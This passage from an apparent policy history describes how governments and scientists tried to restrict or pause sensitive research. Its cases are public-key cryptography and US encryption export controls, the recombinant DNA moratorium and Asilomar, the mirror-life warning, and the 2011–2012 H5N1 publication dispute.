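
A small example shows how RSA works. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the two primes to find a private exponent, 7, which multiplied by the public exponent leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20 (2 × 10, the product of each prime less one). Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.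 An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31, but needs the primes to work out the 7. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. Cocks's version differs mainly in using the published product itself as the exponent.

Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Each raises a shared number to a secret power, divides the result by a large published number, and sends the remainder. Each then does the same to the number they receive, with the same secret power, and both get the same result. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published this method in November 1976. They had proposed the general idea of public-key cryptography that June.

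The documents that Ellis lists make it possible to work out how far the secret results preceded the public ones.

| Result | Secret version | Public version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret, in principle | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
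| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is probably an underestimate, because Ellis says Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up. The idea came after a clumsier scheme, which *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described in January 1974, so the gap could be as long as two years and ten months.

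Few cases come so close to a natural experiment on secrecy. GCHQ's secret held until December 1997, and Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that Ellis died only days before the agency released his account. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. GCHQ kept its secret as well as a government could hope to, but independent rediscovery still ended the value of secrecy within about six years. The rediscoverers' field was tiny. As late as 1982, Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year.

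The experiment is biased, because Ellis explains that agencies reveal such secrets only when they see no further benefit in keeping them, so we mostly hear about discoveries that outsiders have already repeated. At least one secret lasted much longer. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, but kept quiet after talking to the NSA, and academics did not publish it until 1990. Six years is therefore a poor guide to how long secrecy lasts in general, even within cryptography.

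### The NSA and the academics

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports, which covered technical information about encryption. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

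Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal. According to Hellman, the lawyer added that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay the fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work. At the symposium in October, they stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them, and no one was prosecuted. By then it was too late to recall the ideas, because *Scientific American* had described RSA in August and 7,000 people had written to MIT for the technical report.

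The government could act faster against inventors. A 1951 law let the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and disobeying could bring two years in prison. It issued such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, and to three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them in 1978.

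Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA just as Meyer wrote his letter, then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. It would have given cryptography something like the protection the government invoked against *The Progressive* two years later. An internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs calls the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over academic life.

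Inman settled for persuasion. The American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, it proposed in 1981 that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. They could appeal against the agency's advice or ignore it. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

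By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that both sides were satisfied with how they resolved those cases. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says the reviews began in 1980, were still going on in 1996, and had led to only a few requests for changes. Inman, however, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system fell apart after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied. On either account, the reviews hardly slowed publication. The NSA worried that they might not stop a major breakthrough from getting out, because the journal would have the manuscript as soon as the agency did. Gregory Breit's committee on fission papers had also been voluntary, but it operated in wartime, and editors waited for its answer.

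The agency also reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation for cryptography grants, and approved one from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the NSA's history, the proposal was so general that reviewers missed the threat. When Adleman later applied for a grant, the NSA offered to fund the work itself. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results and insisted on funding from the foundation. The foundation agreed, on condition that he show it anything that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision.

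### Exporting a weaker product

Since it could not keep the mathematics secret, the government put more effort into weakening the products that used it. One way to weaken a cipher is to shorten its key. A computer can break a cipher by trying every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. In the 1970s IBM was designing a cipher for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses came to use widely. According to its own history, the NSA pressed for a 48-bit key and compromised with IBM on 56 bits. Companies were reluctant to sell anything outside the national standards, so the shorter key affected far more users than the review of papers did.

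The government could also restrict encryption through export controls. Most encryption was on the Munitions List, which covers goods whose export the State Department controls as weapons. In the early 1990s companies could easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, but they generally needed an arms licence for longer keys. Americans could use any encryption at home. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so officials could use export rules to influence what Americans bought as well.

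The NSA denied doing any harm. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) contains the agency's written answers to questions Abernathy had sent for the *Houston Chronicle*. The agency said that it approved more than 90 per cent of the encryption exports that the State Department referred to it, and that it knew of no American company that the rules had stopped from making or using strong encryption at home. But the approval rate doesn't count products that companies weakened in advance, or never designed, because they expected a refusal.

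A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to search by the mid-1990s. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle time on ordinary workstations to break a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit cipher in three and a half hours. The 40-bit limit had once left foreign users exposed only to well-equipped governments, but by then it left them exposed to students as well. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in under three days.

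Washington also tried to offer strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which contained a strong secret cipher designed by the NSA. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key in two parts and, with legal authorisation, could use it to listen to calls. Almost everyone who commented in writing opposed the plan, but the government adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few people outside government bought one. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the government's access while keeping the encryption. Officials dropped Clipper by 1996 but still sought access to keys. From the end of that year companies could export products with 56-bit encryption for two years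 if they promised to develop systems from which the authorities could recover keys.

### PGP, printed books and the courts

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) without waiting for an export licence. The program let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email with RSA. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years for exporting munitions and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

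The export rules exempted printed books. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a textbook on cryptography but needed a licence to export a disk containing the code printed in it. Officials had a reason for the distinction, since a disk is ready to use, while code in a book takes days to type or scan. But a few volunteers could do that work, so the exemption gave PGP's supporters a legal way to export the program. In 1995 the MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book. Two years later supporters shipped the printed code of a newer version to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

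Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech before publication. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules, which had replaced the State Department's for most commercial encryption. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states upheld her two to one in May 1999, stressing that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another.

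The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger bench, so the ruling is not settled law, although people often cite it that way. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case went back to Patel's court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against what Bernstein was doing.

*Junger v. Daley* produced a narrower ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law, and he feared that teaching them to foreign students would count as an export. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code mainly performs functions and only occasionally expresses ideas. In April 2000 the appeals court for his region reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free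 speech protects source code. It added that the government may still regulate code for a sufficiently important reason, because code also performs functions. The court sent the case back without striking down any export rule. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, which would arise again if the US government tried to classify research on AI.

By then companies had largely got what they wanted. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed them to export retail encryption with keys of any length, after one technical review, to any country except the seven that the US government accused of sponsoring terrorism. Programmers could post publicly available source code without a review if they told the government where it was. The administration had faced pressure not only from the courts but also from software companies, their allies in Congress and a growing number of foreign competitors.

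### Counting the foreign products

Companies fighting the controls needed evidence that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Researchers had been keeping a list of encryption products since 1993, and in December 1997 it contained 656 products from 29 countries outside the United States and 963 American ones. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999) raised the foreign total to 805 products from 35 countries by searching the web and asking specialists. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 of the foreign products used ciphers stronger than DES, and the team judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average.

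The 1999 count showed that a determined buyer had a choice of encryption products, but not how many people used them or how many products there would have been without the controls. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, therefore overstate the result when they say it showed that the controls had done nothing to reduce availability around the world. The 1999 team also had some interest in the answer. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for a company that sold encryption software. When Schneier and colleagues repeated the exercise, they found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Very few of the products from 1999 were still on the list.

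Even so, the surveys help explain why limits on exported products could not keep strong encryption from people who wanted it. The methods were in journals, and any competent programmer could turn them into software without buying a scarce part. Some of the best methods came from other countries, such as IDEA, the Swiss 128-bit cipher that PGP used. Once one programmer had written a good product, copies cost nothing. In the late 1990s an Australian, Farrell McKay, gave away a small program that restored full-strength encryption to export copies of Netscape's browser. The United States was not acting entirely alone, since other big producers had some export controls of their own, but it still could not find a point at which to cut off the supply.

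### What the controls may have delayed

The case for the controls rests on their effect on people who were not looking for encryption. An intelligence agency that intercepts millions of messages benefits if most senders keep the default settings, even if a few careful targets install PGP. American companies supplied much of the world's ordinary software, so a rule that bound only those companies could influence defaults everywhere. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets and that export controls may have discouraged companies from adding security to general-purpose programs. Critics saw this as a drawback, but it was the result the NSA's eavesdroppers wanted from the policy.

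Vermeer similarly concludes that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who probably worried the agencies most, got it anyway. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) also describes the NSA as delaying the use of cryptography in communications networks until the mid-1990s, when it began helping to secure them.

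It is harder to say how long the delay lasted. Netscape released its first browser with encryption at the end of 1994, and the limits on exports mostly ended in January 2000, so the rules held back foreign users of browsers for about five years at most. But encryption did not become normal as soon as the rules ended. Google did not encrypt Gmail connections by default until 2010, and Firefox users did not load more than half of their web pages over encrypted connections until 2017. Export law cannot explain most of this later delay. Encryption used to slow computers down and cost money to set up, and few customers asked for it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that even in the early years people outside government had taken up encryption much more slowly than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. The controls therefore probably added a few years to a delay that would have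 been long without them, and intelligence agencies would have had much of the benefit anyway.

### The bill

The export controls cost American companies sales. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 on Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and then won half of the European market. Encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue, so its American rivals had lost much more than encryption sales. The committee also found that foreign governments and local competitors often told customers that all American products had a back door.

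The NSA damaged its own credibility too. In 1979 Inman said publicly that claims of tampering with DES to weaken it were totally false, and in 1992 the agency told Abernathy that it had never tried to impose a weakness, but its declassified history describes the negotiation over a shorter key. The NSA had also strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, as the National Research Council notes, but it could not take credit without revealing the technique.

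The worst technical damage from the export rules appeared long after they ended. To serve foreign customers in the 1990s, engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into the standards that browsers and websites use to agree on encryption, and some of these options remained after the limits were lifted. Researchers announced a flaw called FREAK in March 2015, and another team announced a related one, Logjam, that May. Both let an attacker who could interfere with a connection make many browsers and websites use the old 512-bit export keys, which by then were easy to break. The NSA's public website was among those that still accepted them. Software makers had to remove the export options from their products. The flaws exposed Americans as much as anyone else, although the limits were never meant to weaken Americans' encryption. In 2023, Vermeer reports, researchers found vulnerabilities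 linked to export-grade encryption in TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries.

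## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: pauses agreed among scientists

Szilard and the NSA both tried to stop scientists from publishing. In July 1974 a group of American biologists instead asked scientists everywhere to stop doing certain experiments that used an already public method. As far as anyone knows, university laboratories in the United States and Western Europe complied for seven months. This is the strongest historical evidence that researchers in several countries can pause their own work.

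Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Some enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, discovered that one of them leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. A researcher can use this enzyme to join a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. When bacteria take up the plasmid, they copy the foreign gene as they multiply.

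### From a phone call to a worldwide appeal

Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz planned to put its genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked other scientists what they thought and postponed the experiment that autumn.

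Two years later, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In April 1974 he and six colleagues met for a day at MIT. By then Boyer, Cohen and a student of Berg's, John Morrow, had also got bacteria to copy frog DNA, which showed that the method worked with animal genes.

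In a letter released on 18 July, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. It asked researchers who wanted to use other animal DNA only to weigh the risks carefully. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to draw up guidelines. It called for an international meeting early in 1975, so scientists knew from the start when they would reconsider the halt.

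Nobody at the April meeting specialised in plasmids, and Cohen feared that the committee would restrict his field more than its own. He threatened to write a rival letter, but Berg invited him to sign the committee's letter instead. Berg later added Boyer, so the two men with the most to gain from continuing the work had publicly agreed to the pause.

### How far laboratories complied

Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words but notes that many scientists protested. Because the letter did not provide for inspections, the phrase can only mean that nobody knows of a breach.

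Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, complied with the letter by stopping plasmid experiments he had already begun, and he sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for even tighter limits. France's government research agency imposed a similar halt that summer through its grant reviews, so French biologists who ignored the letter risked their funding. Within days, Britain set up a committee under Eric Ashby, which reported in January 1975 that scientists could control the potential hazards with suitable precautions.

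Europeans had reasons to resist the pause. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, who had heard a colleague suggest that the Americans were running a "closed shop", in which they would go on exploring their interesting first results while telling everyone else to stop. Joliot-Curie had been just as suspicious of Szilard's pact in 1939. This time the organisers did more to reassure foreign scientists. A member of Berg's committee presented the main points at a workshop in Belgium two months before publication, and the audience generally agreed. Berg then brought the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner onto the committee planning the international meeting. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, helped to pay for Europeans to attend.

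An earlier episode suggests caution about promises in this field. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, worked with unusual hybrids of SV40 and another virus. From about 1972, the NIH shared such viruses with outside scientists only if they signed a promise to take certain precautions. According to Fredrickson, some of them broke that promise.

The Soviet Union is a much bigger exception. Five Soviet scientists attended the 1975 meeting, and their spokesman endorsed its conclusions, though he gave the impression that Soviet molecular biology was lagging. In those same years the Soviet government was secretly setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, described it in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) after moving to the United States. The moratorium restrained scientists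 who worked openly and cared about their colleagues' opinions, but there is no sign that it restrained anyone else.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. About 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

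The scientists disagreed widely about what should follow the halt. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the halt without detailed restrictions. The specialists on animal viruses thought that existing safety rules for cancer viruses were enough for most experiments. At first, only Lewis among them wanted to wait until someone had developed safer carriers for the DNA, but within a day most of the group had moved towards his view. Brenner promoted what he called biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less.

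On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable if somebody fell ill, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over experiments. This alarmed the scientists more than the biological risks had, and Fredrickson writes that it made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. Next morning an overwhelming majority backed Brenner's wording: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the statement as a whole. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording.

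Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) argued in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, and they set out four containment levels.

| Risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to be much more harmful than the old | Restricted access; no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth |
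| Moderate | Some real chance of creating a harmful organism | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs in; weakened bacteria and carriers |
| High | Consequences could be severe | Air locks, showers and treated waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria and carriers |

Scientists would continue to defer a few experiments, those involving DNA from highly dangerous germs, genes for toxins, or cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. Berg and colleagues expected the rules to be strictest at first and to change as scientists learned more about the risks.

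### The guidelines of 1976 and their relaxation

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they bound only researchers it funded.

Local governments wanted a say too. On the evening the guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on whether to allow the research in the city. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn, according to Issues in Science and Technology. If it could not agree on rules, the alternative was a complete ban. The city's ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Cambridge still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the extra controls evidently did not drive the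 field away.

Britain wrote its own code, with stricter demands on laboratory buildings and a national board that considered experiments case by case. EMBO advised the rest of Western Europe to adopt the American guidelines, partly so that no country's scientists would fall behind. EMBO also told the NIH that it saw no justification for tightening the guidelines, and the science journalist Nicholas Wade complained that the Europeans had a kind of veto.

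The same rivalry later helped to loosen the rules. In late 1977 EMBO's advisers and the French authorities approved an experiment with viral DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory, while American rules still required the highest level of containment. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, argued for relaxing the rules at an NIH hearing that December, and *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that American scientists could not. In January 1978 a joint workshop in England concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978.

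Scientists had also learned more by then. A meeting in 1977 had concluded that there was no serious hazard of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into a dangerous germ. EMBO's own experiment showed that none of the recombinant molecules it tested was as infectious as the original viral DNA, though EMBO was not citing those results until 1980. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that evidence and competition both favored relaxing the rules. It is therefore hard to tell from this case whether the rules would have held if the evidence had shown danger and a European laboratory had gone ahead regardless.

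For most recombinant DNA work, the delay was no more than seven months. Americans who wanted to put viral DNA into bacteria waited up to four and a half years, unless they could get into one of the few high-containment laboratories. Europe's new central laboratory in Heidelberg built such a facility, but it soon became obsolete.

### Why the pause held

The field was small enough for Berg to choose the conference's guest list himself. The leading laboratories trained one another's students, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result unnoticed. The NIH funded most of the American work and some of the European work, including at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Once the NIH adopted the Asilomar rules, scientists who depended on its grants had a strong reason to follow them.

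Little private money was at stake in July 1974, but that changed quickly. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, during the moratorium. Morrow and another co-author refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Stanford officials worried about how it would look to seek a patent while the university's own scientists were telling everyone else to go slow, and Berg feared that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Most researchers in the field did not learn of the application until after Asilomar. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, and a race began to produce insulin in bacteria, during which a group at UCSF broke the rules that came out of Asilomar. One breach does not prove that commerce was to blame, but the moratorium was never tested under that kind of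 commercial pressure.

The pause also required little sacrifice. Scientists gave up two classes of experiment for a few months and could continue nearly all their other work. Afterwards they accepted tiresome precautions in exchange for permission to proceed. Berg says that the participants had a stake in letting the science advance and in writing the rules themselves. He doubts that the model would work for stem cells or for altering human genes, because many opponents of that research have ethical or religious objections that safety measures would not address.

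These conditions were all present at once, so we cannot say which mattered most. Szilard's field was also small, but it had no common funder, and he could not tell Joliot-Curie when the silence would end.

### Weapons, ethics and the missing hazards

David Baltimore, who opened the conference, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, argued in an open letter that biologists should not regulate themselves without public involvement. Copies circulated, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer of MIT, a member of the group, until he proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control research.

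Berg replies that these possibilities lay far in the future, while scientists were already planning the experiments that worried him. His answer is fair for human genetics, since a three-day meeting that tried to cover every issue would probably have failed to reach agreement. It is less convincing for weapons, because the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons at the time.

Other critics thought that the conference had the wrong experts. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" because so few had ever handled dangerous germs. He was closer to the truth about the risks of the research than they were. According to Berg, scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

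Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, argues that we should not judge the conference by what nobody knew in 1975. He is right if the question is whether the pause was wise. But the good safety record limits what the case can tell us about other technologies, because biologists never had to keep forgoing something that had proved both dangerous and profitable.

### Mirror life: stopping before anyone can start

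Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but organisms consistently use only one. Their proteins are built almost entirely from "left-handed" components. Chemists can make mirror-image proteins and DNA. Mirror life would be a whole organism made of such molecules, and nobody was close to building one when biologists first warned about it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024). They feared that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread among people, animals and plants. They thought that making such bacteria was at least a decade away and would take major investment. They wrote that nobody should create mirror life, and funders should refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence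 showed that it would be safe. Like the 1974 letter, the warning came partly from people who were stopping their own work, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell.

Scientists discussed the question at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Much of the debate is about which research to restrict. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs, and the 2024 article explicitly supports research on them. But some of the tools that would help chemists make such drugs would also bring a mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image enzymes, objected in *Nature* in 2025 to restrictions broad enough to cover this chemistry. His objection matters because banning the steps towards a mirror cell could seriously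 hinder chemists' work, while a ban on the finished organism would hardly affect it today.

Stopping work on mirror bacteria this early gives scientists advantages that Berg lacked. No company sells the bacteria, and no rival laboratory is a few months from making them. Since the work would need large grants over many years, a handful of funders could block most of it by refusing them. Influenza researchers, by contrast, declared their moratorium in 2012 only after two groups had done the disputed experiments.

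It is also harder to know whether a restriction on mirror bacteria is justified. In the 1970s biologists could test the risks of recombinant DNA on mice and relax the rules when the results came in. Biologists today can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but the most direct test of mirror bacteria would require making some. The restriction therefore has no natural end date, and it has to outlast the people who agreed to it. If nobody has built a mirror cell by 2045, the reason may be technical difficulty rather than the restriction.

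## The H5N1 papers and the pause in US funding for risky virus research

By 2011, two groups had written up the disputed influenza experiments. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both had studied how H5N1, a strain of bird flu, could spread between mammals. The US government had helped pay for the work. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

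H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them. But Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing?* reports that by 2012 it had killed roughly 60 per cent of the 602 people known to have caught it. The real death rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go unnoticed. The two virologists wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a pandemic, so that health agencies could watch for it and prepare vaccines. Their critics feared that a laboratory accident would start one, or that somebody would repeat the work to start one deliberately.

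### An advisory board asks for cuts

The US government had set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005 to advise it on research of this kind, but the board had no power to stop a paper. In its first case, it voted unanimously to let *Science* publish the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. It also suggested changes to the text, but the National Academies note that the journal did not make them. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) reports that the editor of *Science* said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

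On 20 December 2011 the board announced that it had asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the general conclusions of the H5N1 papers but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. It had never made such a request before. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get the full versions. Fouchier and Kawaoka reluctantly agreed. On 20 January 2012 they and nearly 40 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible.

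In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a group of mostly influenza specialists, who reached the opposite conclusion. They wanted the journals to publish both papers in full after a delay, and the researchers to extend their halt. American officials then asked the board to reconsider.

The board met on 29 and 30 March, read revised manuscripts and heard from Kawaoka and Fouchier. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm, and that the findings might help health agencies monitor wild viruses. It also worried that withholding results would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the NIH, which ran the board, had picked speakers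 who favoured publication.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the board's request had delayed the details by four to six months. The researchers' own halt caused a longer delay, lasting until January 2013. Americans and others who relied on US money then had to wait a little more for new funding rules.

### Why nobody could redact the papers

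By December 2011 the board was trying to withhold results that many people already knew. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta that September, and colleagues, editors and reviewers had seen both manuscripts. Tu reports that Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile". Ebright wanted governments to stop the experiments themselves.

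The board's plan also depended on a system for sharing the missing details, and no such system existed. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, admitted this to a congressman who had criticised the government's handling of the papers. The editors of both journals said they did not know how to give the information to legitimate scientists and no one else. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified among hundreds of researchers in many countries. Tu points out that a secret weapons programme inside a national laboratory could also have claimed a legitimate need. In a 2016 report quoted by Evans and colleagues, the board itself described efforts to restrict unclassified research to those who need it as "to date unsuccessful".

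Export law made selective sharing even harder. Details that the researchers had agreed to withhold for security reasons could lose the exemption from US export controls that covers fundamental research. Sending them to a laboratory in Vietnam or Indonesia, where H5N1 was killing people, might then have required a licence, even though posting them online for everyone would not have.

Classification was the other option, but under the Reagan directive of 1985 officials are supposed to decide on it before they award a grant, and Fouchier's laboratory was in another country. The government also had no authority to order cuts in a paper it did not own or control.

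Evans and colleagues still defend censorship in extreme cases. They argue that scientists and editors should not always make the final decision, because they gain from publishing and often cannot see the classified information needed to judge a threat. That is a good reason to give governments some power over the most dangerous results. But that power would not have helped much in December 2011, when the results had already reached many people.

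### The Dutch export licence

In early April 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish, a problem Kawaoka did not have. European Union rules control exports of certain dangerous germs, including highly pathogenic bird flu viruses, and of the technology for producing them, which includes written information. The government considered sending the manuscript to an American journal an export, much as emailing confidential drawings of a machine would be. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he sent it without permission. According to Tu, he could not even discuss the work with foreigners.

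The European rules exempt information in the public domain. They also exempt basic scientific research, which they define as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not directed at a specific practical aim. Fouchier thought his paper qualified as basic research, but the government disagreed. The public-domain exemption was little help to him, because the paper would become public only after he had sent it abroad for publication. He said at first that he would defy the order, but in late April he applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it within days.

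Erasmus went to court anyway to establish that Fouchier had never needed an export licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It reasoned that the European Union had written the export rules to prevent the spread of weapons, so courts should read the exemptions narrowly. It held that Fouchier's study had a practical aim, so it went beyond basic research. The court also held that using published methods did not put the paper in the public domain, because Fouchier had combined them in a new way to get a new result.

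Much of virology has a practical aim, such as a better vaccine. The European Society for Virology wrote to the president of the European Commission that October to warn about the consequences for ordinary research on listed viruses.

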